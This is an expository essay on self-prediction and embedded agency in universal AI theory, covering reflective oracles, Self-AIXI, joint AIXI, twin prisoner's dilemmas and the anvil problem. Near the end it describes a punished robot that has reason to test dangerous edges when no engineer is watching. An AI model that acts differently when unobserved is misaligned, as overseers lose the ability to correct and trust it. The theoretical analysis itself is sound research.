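With the oracle, agents can predict the contrary program correctly. If an agent asks whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3, the oracle always answers yes, and if it asks about 0.7, the oracle always answers no. Similarly, if a driver uses the oracle to avoid whichever road a predictor rates as more likely, the driver ends up taking each road half the time, and the predictor is right to give each a probability of 50%.

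Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to show that one oracle can obey the rules for every program at once, even though the programs' behavior depends on its answers and its answers depend on their behavior. The argument uses an infinite table that lists, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers yes, and for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. A correction replaces each program's entry with the one that follows from its next step of computation, and each of the oracle's entries with what the rules require. A table that this correction can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle.

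For the contrary program, the correction turns any $x$ below ½ into 1 and any $x$ above ½ into 0. If the oracle also had to give a definite answer at ½, the correction would change every value of $x$. Because the oracle may randomise there, every value from 0 to 1 is acceptable at ½, including ½ itself, so the table can stay as it is. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to many entries at once. It applies when the acceptable corrections of each table include everything between any two of them, and when a limit of acceptable corrections is itself acceptable. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version that covers infinitely many entries.

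### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Two deterministic programs playing to win cannot both predict each other correctly, because whatever the coins show, one player has lost and would have won by showing the other side. They also cannot predict each other by simulation, because the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, without end.

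Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins with probability $h_2$ by showing heads and $1-h_2$ by showing tails. In the construction of Fallenstein and colleagues, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{h_2-(1-h_2)+1}{2}=h_2,$$

which is above ½ exactly when heads is the better choice. The player never has to calculate $h_2$, because its program only has to run the game with the other player in it. It asks the oracle whether this program's probability is above ½, and shows heads if the answer is yes. The second player does the same with its own payoffs, and its program outputs 1 with probability $1-h_1$.

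Suppose $h_1$ were above ½. Then $1-h_1$ would be below ½, so the second player would always get the answer no, and $h_2$ would be 0. The first player would then always get no as well, making $h_1$ 0, which is a contradiction. If $h_1$ were below ½, the same steps would make $h_2$ 1 and then $h_1$ 1, which is also a contradiction. So $h_1$ is exactly ½. $h_2$ must also be ½, since any other value would make $h_1$ 0 or 1. Each player makes a single query and follows the answer, and the oracle supplies all the randomness.

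This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which each player's behavior is best given what the others do. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and must choose the same side, one reflective oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. The drivers' reasoning doesn't settle which side they choose, and they can rely on each other only because they consult the same oracle.

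### Agents that believe in agents like themselves

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the ordinary programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, can reason about environments that contain reasoners as powerful as itself.

Leike and colleagues prove the two facts that give such agents a grain of truth. First, the weighted average of all the environments in the new class behaves like a member of the class, once the oracle has filled in any missing probability. Second, for every environment in the class, a program with access to the oracle can follow an optimal policy. Calculating the values of two actions more and more precisely never shows that they are exactly equal, so the agent asks the oracle which action is better and accepts a random answer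 if they tie. Together, these facts mean that a Bayes-optimal agent is the same kind of program as its hypotheses, so it gives positive weight to worlds that contain other agents like itself. This holds for any prior whose weights a program can approach from below, such as one that favors short programs.

No reflective oracle is computable, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit computable. Their method builds a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks it by running the programs in those queries for $k$ steps. It extends the table if it is consistent so far and backtracks if it gets stuck, and the answers eventually converge.

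| What one would like to compute | How computable it is | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Not limit computable | Leike and Hutter |
| AIXI to within $\varepsilon$ of the best value | Limit computable | Leike and Hutter |
| A reflective oracle | Never computable; limit computable for at least one oracle | Leike and colleagues |
| Optimal policies for agents that know the game and one another's policies, in any computable game | Limit computable | Leike and colleagues |
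| Policies for agents that know neither, whose chance of being within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply approaches 1 in every computable game | Limit computable, using Thompson sampling | Leike and colleagues |

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to any finite number of actions. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, concede that the earlier work did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned Bayesian agents in a known repeated game rather than agents that use Thompson sampling. The new proof covers that case. Suppose the players of a computable, infinitely repeated game can see one another's moves, know their own payoffs, and play Bayes-optimally on the belief that the others' policies belong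 to the oracle class. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, their play from some time on closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy. The players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian too. Wyeth and colleagues add that this outcome is natural only to the extent that giving all the players a common oracle is natural.

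Kusum applies the same class to pure prediction. The reflective predictor gives every history at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that any one hypothesis gives it, where $K$ is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest description. A hypothesis with a 20-bit description can therefore give a history at most about a million times the probability that the predictor gives it, however long the history. Kusum shows that the predictor also learns rules that cover only part of the data. If every second bit repeats the one before it, the predictor learns this even when the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI failed on this kind of pattern. The result also covers rules that only limit the probability of the next bit.

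### What the oracle reveals about an untried strategy

Suppose an agent with a reflective oracle has B's code but has never used B. With a few queries, it can find out which road B would recommend for problem 1,001 without running B. It can also check whether B will meet any particular deadline, for example by asking the oracle about a program that runs B for a million steps and reports whether B has finished.

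The agent can't always find out whether B will ever finish. A program that never finishes has no output, and the oracle may treat it as if it output a 1, a 0 or a random mixture of the two. If the agent asks about a program that runs B and then outputs 1, the oracle must answer yes if B finishes, but it may also answer yes if B doesn't. Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles.

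The agent also can't use the oracle to find out how the real world would respond to B's answer. It can use the oracle to work out what would follow in each environment it considers possible, but it still has to learn which of them it is in, and this brings back the problems of the last section. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two reflective Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds but could win all of them by showing tails, tails, heads. Neither agent ever improves, because each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it in its routine, even though both have a grain of truth.

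Thompson sampling avoids this outcome, but the agents still typically do not learn what would happen in situations that never come up. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable for agents that start without knowing their environment.

### Agents without an oracle

A reflective oracle returns the output of any program in response to a query, however long the program would take to run. Even a weak agent can use one to look up a stronger agent's probabilities for each action. The agent with 20-bit hypotheses has no oracle, so it would have to predict a stronger agent by some other means. It would need a way for a computation of 1,000 steps to reach accurate conclusions about one of a billion steps, and the theory of reflective oracles doesn't provide one.

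Leike and colleagues suggest that practical methods might come from the limit-computable oracle, since a computer can approximate it. However, the first ten queries alone, with answers rounded to multiples of 1/1,024, already allow about $10^{30}$ possible tables. A method that approaches an ideal in the limit may also still do badly when it stops early. In the discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, one commenter pointed out that a full search of chess is infeasible, while searching a few moves ahead and roughly evaluating the positions works well. The person who had commented about practical strategies replied with the example of series for π. Many series converge to π, so their convergence can't explain why some do better than others after a few terms. For instance, ten terms of Leibniz's series give 3.0418, while ten terms of Nilakantha's give 3.1418. The quality of a bounded self-model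 likewise depends on the method the agent uses to build it, as well as on the ideal that the method approaches.

Perhaps a bounded agent doesn't need an exact model of itself. It could treat itself as one more object in the world and learn an approximate model of that object from experience. It would only have to predict a reasoner no more powerful than itself. But an agent that runs every hypothesis up to some limit is, like AIXI, not among its own hypotheses, so the usual guarantee that learning will succeed does not apply. The approach might still work without anyone understanding why, but then it would be hard to say when to trust it.

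The agent could also leave itself out of the model and directly predict whatever it cares about, such as its arrival time given the weather and the destination. This can work well until a part of its code that it has never used begins to matter. Suppose the agent's code uses A while a certain bridge is open and B when the bridge is closed, and the bridge has never closed. The agent may have predicted its arrival times perfectly for ten years, but it used A on every one of those days. Two self-models that agree about all of those days can still disagree about the day the bridge closes, and the agent may have no way to learn what the B branch does before running it.

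An agent whose model included the code could sometimes do better, for example by proving a limit on how long B takes. If it found no proof, it would remain logically uncertain about B. An agent with a reflective oracle can usually remove that uncertainty by querying the oracle.

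## What an agent gains by predicting its own actions

AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them. It searches through everything it could do from now on and assumes it will carry out the best plan it finds. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per turn, a search 20 turns deep covers $4^{20}$ histories, or about a trillion. An agent with a good self-model could avoid most of this search by choosing only its next action and predicting the rest of its behavior as it predicts other events.

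An agent that predicts its own actions can be wrong about its later choices. It has plenty of evidence about how it behaves in familiar situations, but none about how it would behave in situations it avoids.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), designed an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a weighted average $\xi$ of possible environments. It also has a weighted average of the policies it might be following,

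$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),$$

where $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the probability it gives to following policy $\pi$. Percepts change the weights on environments and actions change the weights on policies, in both cases by Bayes' rule. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\xi(\cdot\mid h,a)}\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(hae)\big].$$

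Here $r$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(hae)$ is the value the agent expects if it goes on to behave as $\zeta$ predicts.

This rule looks only one action ahead, but it effectively plans further ahead as $\zeta$ learns. At first, $\zeta$ may predict fairly aimless behavior. The agent picks the best action available each time, so its actual choices are somewhat better than predicted. As $\zeta$ learns to predict these better choices, the value estimates come to include them, and the next choice improves on behavior that has already been improved once. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as one-step planning on top of predicted one-step planning, which amounts to two steps, and so on.

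Game-playing programs such as MuZero use a similar method, training a network to predict the moves that a search would find. Catt and colleagues asked when self-prediction is as good as full planning. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if two assumptions hold. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The paper does not give a class of policies for which this is true, but reflective oracles can supply one. The other assumption, which is much more doubtful, concerns what the agent expects of itself after actions it does not take.

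### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, has a single distribution over whole histories, actions included:

$$\xi_U(h)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h).$$

Each $\nu_i$ is a distribution that some program can approach from below. To predict a percept, the agent divides the probability of the history with that percept by the probability of the history without it,

$$\xi_U(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi_U(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)},$$

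and it follows the best policy for the environment that these predictions describe. Because the action appears in both terms, taking it changes the weights. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the agent's action a high probability, even before the percept arrives.

This helps explain why, as the last section described, an adversary's choice of actions can keep joint AIXI from learning a world that repeats each action back. AIXI has a candidate environment that fits this world perfectly, and no action can count against it because AIXI's candidates do not predict actions. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the adversary's actions, a sequence no program could produce, so a hypothesis that gets every percept right can lose weight to one that predicts the actions better.

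Rescaling the predictions fixes this in deterministic environments because some of the probability that joint AIXI fails to give to the right percept goes to no percept at all. Under some hypotheses the history can stop, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Suppose the model gives the right percept 0.3 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.699 for the possibility that nothing follows. Rescaling the first two numbers to add up to 1 gives the right percept about 0.997. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this normalisation also works in environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

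Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself, so nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in ordinary environments. Its choices are not computable either, so it might produce the adversary's sequence.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues also has a single weighted average, in its case over universes $\lambda$:

$$\rho(h)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h).$$

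The agent's self-model is $\rho(a\mid h)$ and its environment model is $\rho(e\mid h,a)$. Formally, this agent is close to joint AIXI, but Meulemans and colleagues choose the class of universes to include universes that contain the agent itself. This is possible with reflective oracles, or with a related device of their own that answers questions about the mixture's predictions. The agent's prior then has a grain of truth, so both models become accurate about what the agent actually does and sees.

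The agent can find the best policy for the environment model by planning all its later actions without using the self-model, or it can plan only its next $k$ actions and let the self-model predict the rest. With $k=1$, the second method is Self-AIXI's rule applied to $\rho$.

| Agent | What it has beliefs about | What its own action is evidence about | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | Nothing | Plans all its later actions |
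| Self-AIXI | Environments and, separately, policies | Its policy | Chooses one action and predicts the rest |
| Joint AIXI | Whole histories | Its policy and its environment | Plans all its later actions |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Universes that include the agent | Its policy and its environment | Plans all its later actions, or $k$ of them and predicts the rest |

An agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are coupled if learning about one can change its beliefs about the other. Coupling is useful when the world contains similar agents. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe the agent's policy, and the world contains one other agent with the same policy and little else. Describing the two agents separately takes about 40 bits, but describing the policy once and adding that both use it takes little more than 20. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore gives such universes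 extra weight. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction error is proportional to description length, so coupling roughly halves that limit, although the actual error need not fall by as much. Averaged over the universes the agent considers possible, predictions from coupled beliefs are at least as good as those from the separate beliefs one gets by ignoring the connection.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

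With the payoffs Meulemans and colleagues use, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the twin version, the agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself.

Let $p$ be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and $q$ the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3q+(1-q)=1+2q$, so the agent should cooperate if

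$$p-q>\tfrac12.$$

If an agent knows that neither player's move can affect the other's, and it has separate beliefs about itself and the other player, it sets $p=q$. Defecting is then worth 1 more than cooperating, whatever $p$ is. An agent with coupled beliefs that is certain it faces a copy sets $p=1$ and $q=0$. It expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

Causal decision theory, which values an action by what it brings about, recommends defection even here, because the agent's action does not affect the twin's and defecting adds 1 to the agent's payoff in either case. Evidential decision theory values an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, so it recommends cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential decision theory, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. Coupled beliefs do not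 require evidential decision theory, since a causal agent could hold the same beliefs over universes and, while planning, update them only on percepts.

In a repeated version of the game, the agents are copies but do not know it. Each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise takes the other's policy to be an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior defects for the first $k$ rounds against a defector. If both players have defected for $k$ rounds, the copy hypothesis gave this a probability of $m_k$, because only one policy had to be a defector. The independent hypothesis gave it $m_k^2$. The probability that the other player is a copy is now

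$$\beta_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

A copy always matches the agent's move, while an independent player's probability of cooperating doesn't depend on what the agent does. So $p-q$ equals $\beta_k$, and the agents start cooperating once $\beta_k$ exceeds one half.

Suppose 5% of policies always defect against a defector, and half of the other policies still defecting switch to cooperating in each round. With $\alpha=0.1$, the probability of facing a copy, $\beta_k$, reaches 0.504 after four rounds, and both agents cooperate in the fifth. Their cooperation raises this probability to about 0.79, because an independent player would probably have defected again, and both agents cooperate from then on.

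With $\alpha=0.04$, however, $\beta_k$ never rises above about 0.45, so the agents defect forever. They are exact copies, but they never become more confident of it than that, because two unrelated players who always defect would produce the same history. One round of cooperation would provide better evidence, but neither agent has a reason to try it.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues classify both outcomes as subjective embedded equilibria. As in Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best given its beliefs, which assign the right probabilities to everything that happens in actual play. Unlike in Kalai and Lehrer's version, an agent's beliefs may connect the others' actions with its own.

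In an approximate version of this equilibrium, the agents' beliefs only have to be close to correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games, embedded agents that plan fully reach such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history nonzero probability. If the agents' beliefs about themselves are separate from their beliefs about others, this reduces to the older result that play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

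The exact version needs a definition of what an agent believes about actions it is certain not to take, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit. Suppose the agent gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to both players cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. If it defects, it expects its twin to defect with probability $\varepsilon/\varepsilon=1$, and this stays at 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Cooperation is therefore the best action, and the agent never observes anything that contradicts its belief. But if the $\varepsilon$ is instead given to the agent defecting while the twin cooperates, the limit is still certain mutual cooperation, yet defecting now looks better. Both versions predict the same actual play, so the agent cannot use experience to tell which is correct.

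When agents don't know the payoffs and also have to learn what rewards follow their actions, subjective embedded equilibrium excludes almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be such an equilibrium in any environment if the agents have suitable dogmatic beliefs. The same is true of the older concept without coupling.

An agent without coupled beliefs can also imitate the effect of coupling by giving weight to an environment in which the other player copies its move. It then cooperates because it falsely believes that its action causes the other player to cooperate. More generally, Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that if Self-AIXI's hypotheses are programs with a reflective oracle, its two separate mixtures together give every history the same probability as a single joint mixture, up to a constant factor. Keeping the mixtures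 separate then only biases the agent's starting beliefs, so Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it is not.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth describes a case that someone writing as Diffractor suggested to him. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

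Let staying be worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. The agent has never been in the water, and its self-model gives a probability of 0.4 that it would swim. It therefore values jumping in at

$$0.4\times1+0.6\times0=0.4,$$

which is less than 0.5, so it stays where it is.

The agent's only mistake is about what its own decision rule would output in a situation it has never been in. Its model of the world needs no correction, because the agent already knows that swimming would get it across and that sinking would kill it. If it were in the water, it would compare the value of swimming, 1, with the value of sinking, 0, and swim.

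The agent cannot correct this mistake by staying on land. Its self-model might consist of two policies, one that would swim, with weight 0.4, and one that would sink, with weight 0.6. Both policies stay on land, so each day there fits them equally well, and the weights are the same after a thousand days. AIXI would jump on the first day, because it plans the jump and the swimming together and assumes it will do both.

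The doubtful assumption in the convergence proof for Self-AIXI rules this case out. Catt and colleagues call it "sensible off-policy", and Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)$ be the gap between the best value the agent could achieve after a history $h$, judged by its own model of the environment, and the value it expects given its self-model. The assumption is that, from some turn on,

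$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big]\quad\text{for some } c<\tfrac1\gamma.$$

On the left, the agent takes the action that leads to the largest gap, and on the right, the one it actually chooses. So no action may lead to a gap much larger than the one the agent already has.

In the island example, suppose the choice comes up every day and the discount factor is 0.9. Each day on the first island gives a reward of 0.5. The day of the jump gives no reward, and every day after that gives 1 if the agent swims and 0 if it sinks. On land, the best achievable value is 0.9, because the day of the jump gives no reward. The self-model predicts staying forever, which is worth 0.5, so the gap after staying is 0.4. In the water, the best achievable value is 1 and the agent expects 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. That is 1.5 times as large, but the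 assumption requires a ratio below 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

If the agent instead gave itself a probability $s$ of swimming, the gap in the water would be $1-s$, and the assumption would hold only if $s$ were above 5/9. The agent values jumping at $0.9s$, which also exceeds 0.5 only if $s$ is above 5/9. So in this example, the assumption holds exactly when the agent already gives swimming a high enough probability to jump. Wyeth makes the same criticism in general terms, arguing that the assumption essentially builds in the conclusion by including the knowledge that the agent would swim.

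Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the assumption apart from some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues state that the assumption fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which average over all programs and give shorter ones more weight. If they are right, the proof does not cover the universal prior, which is the one we would most like it to cover.

### Ways off the island

An agent that plans two actions ahead would jump, because it would choose the swimming as well as the jump. But if the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent could give up before any of them, it has to plan all eleven actions, because with a shorter plan it relies on its self-model to predict the remaining strokes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizon grows without limit reach an approximate equilibrium without the doubtful assumption, but these agents have to do more and more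 of the searching that self-prediction was meant to avoid.

An agent that plans the whole crossing also assumes it will control every stroke. Unlike an agent that predicts its own actions, it can't allow for the possibility that cold water will make it lose control of its limbs. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent tradeoffs between trusting oneself to carry out a plan and being able to learn that one won't.

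Coupled beliefs offer another way, if somebody else has been in the water. Suppose the agent watches another agent jump in and swim across, and thinks there is an even chance that the other is a copy of itself. If it is a copy, it swims exactly when the first agent would. If it is not, it swims with probability 0.4. The other's success then has a probability of 0.7 if the first agent is a swimmer and 0.2 if it is a sinker. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent would swim rises to

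$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.2}=0.7,$$

which is enough to make it jump. In Self-AIXI, what the agent sees leaves the weights on its two possible policies where they were, because only its own actions change them.

Here the agent has learned something about its own untried behavior, but only because another agent acted first. The inference also depends on the probability that the other agent is a copy. If that probability were 10% instead of 50%, the same observation would raise the agent's estimate only from 0.4 to 0.46, and it would stay on land.

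### Trusting one's own later choices

Perhaps the agent could start out confident that it will keep choosing well. Wyeth proposed a theorem to this effect for a design he calls self-reflective AIXI, which combines joint AIXI's single distribution with Self-AIXI's one-step rule. Its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, so they include its own behavior.

Suppose the true environment is deterministic, and the agent is at least $1-\delta$ confident that it is in that environment and following its own decision rule. According to the proposed theorem, for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ small enough that the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The agent would only need to expect that it will keep choosing the best next action each time, without assuming that its later actions will be optimal.

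Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is broken. The proof fails because the agent can undervalue actions it does not take. He thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair, but he does not believe the theorem is true as stated. The note was still there in May 2026.

The island example shows how this undervaluing can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in the hypothesis that it follows its own rule, and the rule's output is to stay. To value jumping, the agent asks what would follow if it jumped. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so a jump would refute it. All the weight would then pass to the hypotheses that held the remaining 1%, which may give swimming a probability of only 0.4. The agent therefore values jumping at 0.4 and stays, as its self-model predicted. Raising its confidence to 99.9999% would not help, because a jump would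 still refute the hypothesis.

Suppose instead that the rule's output is to jump and then swim. The hypothesis with 99% of the weight is consistent with jumping, so the agent is almost certain that it will swim after it jumps, and it jumps. Both self-models are consistent with the behavior they produce, but the agent gets 0.5 with one and 1 with the other. It can't tell which of the two it has from its confidence that it will follow its own rule. Presumably a cooperative oracle would have to select the better one.

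The result also depends on whether the agent updates its beliefs about its policy on the action it is considering. An agent that is 99% sure its policy is "stay on land, but swim if in the water", and keeps this confidence while it considers jumping, would value the jump at $0.99+0.01\times0.4=0.994$ and go in. According to Wyeth, Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Self-AIXI makes this update, though he thinks they intend it to. Without the update, the agent escapes the trap only if it already has the right belief about what it would do in the water. It cannot have learned this from its record on land, since "stay on land, but sink if in the water" fits that record equally well.

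### Can an agent predict the choice it is making?

All these designs with a self-model assign probabilities to the action the agent is about to choose. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such probabilities. Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wyeth applies it to AIXI, which plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration, partly because they would be useless. A driver choosing between the coast road and the inland road compares how well each is likely to turn out, without using the probability that she will take the coast road.

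Spohn and Levi also appealed to betting. On one traditional view, a person's probability for an event is the highest price they would pay for a ticket that pays \$1 if it happens. Suppose the driver prefers the inland road by \$1, and someone offers her a ticket that pays \$10 if she takes the coast road. She would gain by buying it at any price below \$9 and then taking the coast road. If the ticket were for the inland road, she would gain at any price below \$10. These prices imply probabilities of 0.9 and 1, which add up to more than 1 even though she can take only one road. The prices reflect what she could earn by changing or keeping her route, not how likely she thought either route was.

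Levi also argued that if the driver is sure she will choose rationally and has worked out that the inland road is better, she must be certain that she will take it. She would then no longer regard the coast road as possible, and would have nothing left to decide.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments from betting and uselessness in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. The betting example can be read as showing a problem with using bets to measure belief. The ticket gives the driver a new reason to take the coast road, so her response to it does not reveal what she believed before the offer or show that she believed nothing.

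James Joyce likewise argued in 2002 that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. He accepted that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying them, but thought that they help to explain how a decision leads to action. In his view, someone who decides to take the inland road comes to believe that she will, and this self-fulfilling belief helps cause her to take it. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments against assigning probabilities to one's own options and defends doing so. It would be odd if a friend who knew the driver's habits could be 95% sure of her route while she, with the same evidence and more, could have no opinion until she had finished thinking.

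The replies seem right that an agent can have probabilities for its own actions, but Spohn's point that these probabilities are useless still has some force. In the repeated game between copies, the agents' choice depended on $p-q$, which equaled the probability of facing a copy. The agent's probability of cooperating did not affect the result. An agent could also start from beliefs about what would follow each of its actions, without first giving those actions probabilities.

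In the island example, the useful prediction is about a later choice. If the agent decides now on both the jump and the swimming, then swimming is one of its present options, and on Levi's view the agent should not try to predict whether it will swim. If it decides only whether to jump, swimming is a future event like any other, and the agent needs a probability for it. Levi's thesis does not determine whether the agent should decide on both now or only on the jump. That depends on whether its present decision can really fix what it will do in the water.

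## Learning that one's thinking depends on hardware

The agent on the island misjudged its later choices because it was wrong about its own decision rule. An agent can also misjudge them because something is going to damage the machine that carries out the rule. AIXI does not allow for either problem. As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, AIXI interacts with its environment from the outside, and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. This assumption would be false for a close approximation of AIXI running in a robot, because the robot's computer could be damaged like any other physical object.

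### The anvil problem

In the anvil problem, the robot finds an anvil and considers dropping it on its own computer. Some of AIXI's hypotheses may describe the computer in detail, including the dent the anvil would make. But AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing actions after the impact, even if those actions no longer have any effect. None of its hypotheses represents the anvil as ending the computation that chooses its actions. The only direct test would be to drop the anvil, and AIXI could not use the result afterward.

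In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) debates Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests a device that scans the machine's transistors and reports their states to the agent, which could then learn how its hardware works and how the hardware's states correlate with its behavior. Bensinger answers that the agent would become very good at predicting the scanner's reports but would still assume that its future actions will come from correctly updating on its memories. That assumption is built into the equation that defines AIXI, so no report from the scanner can change it.

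Xia also suggests adding programs that halt to AIXI's hypotheses, so that it can at least consider its own end. Bensinger objects that a program that reproduces all the agent's experience and then halts is longer than one that reproduces it and continues. If the instruction to halt takes 5 extra bits, the halting program starts with 1/32 of the other's weight. Both programs fit all the agent's experience so far, so the ratio never changes.

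People who see others die or get drunk can draw conclusions about themselves, because they count themselves as the same kind of being. AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so Bensinger doubts that it could infer its own fate from another AIXI's.

### An end to experience

Some of AIXI's standard hypotheses, like some of joint AIXI's, leave a chance that no further percept follows. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this as the chance that the agent dies, since it can't act again without a percept. The paper proves that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0.

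AIXI can therefore consider the end of its experience, contrary to part of Bensinger's argument. But it may have no reason to connect that end with anvils, and staying alive will not give it one. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one on which it is safe and one on which it has a 10% chance of dying every turn. If it is still alive after 20 turns, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis has fallen to

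$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{1+0.9^{20}}\approx 0.11,$$

and after 50 turns it is about 0.005. The weight falls in this way even if the dangerous hypothesis is true and the agent has merely been lucky, because the agent only updates on turns it survives.

Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk. Its estimate for actions it does not take may stay high. An agent can therefore believe all its life that anvils are fatal, or that they are harmless, depending on which it believed at the start.

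### Children, pain and human dualists

Defenders of AIXI reply that no learner knows about a danger it has never met. One commenter on Bensinger's dialogue wrote that his own children would have been maimed or killed by this kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since any agent can fall into a trap that its experience gives it no way to recognize. Bensinger accepted the comparison but distinguished errors caused by too little data from those caused by a bad prior. Children come to understand death as they grow up. Bensinger wrote that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI also acquired a conception of death in time, but the defenders' reply doesn't show that it would.

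Another commenter proposed that AIXI could learn from losing hardware if one agent ran on several machines in different cities, with shared data. When a machine is lost, the agent can no longer see or act in that city, but it keeps running on the others. It can then infer that losing every machine would leave it unable to see or act anywhere, which is reason enough to protect the last one. It might still believe that it would go on making choices without any machines.

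The engineers could also use pain, by lowering the robot's reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. The robot would learn to leave the anvil alone without knowing why. Bensinger points out that this works only for dangers that the engineers foresee and that the robot can approach gradually. A robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge of a cliff, so it can't learn to stay away from edges. If it notices that punishment comes only when an engineer's hand is near a button, it has a reason to test the edge when nobody is there. A punishment severe enough to prevent this might dominate everything else the robot does. With pain sensors in its body, no engineer would have to press a button, but the sensors wouldn't help with a danger that kills at the first touch.

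Pain poses a further difficulty if engineers make it a negative reward. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will seek certain death if all rewards are negative, because death is worth 0 and every other outcome is worth less. If rewards are never negative, the agent will avoid certain death as long as some other action has a value above 0. So a robot that receives negative rewards for pain, and comes to expect more pain than pleasure, will prefer the anvil. The engineers would do better to represent pain as a smaller positive reward.

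Hutter doubts that the anvil problem matters in practice. According to Wyeth's comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Hutter expects the agent to form a model of its hardware by watching itself through its camera as it acts, much as we see our own hand when we write. Another commenter observed that people who believe in immortal souls still wear helmets and go to hospital. People have often thought of the mind as separate from the body, but they learned from head injuries and alcohol that physical events can change how they think.

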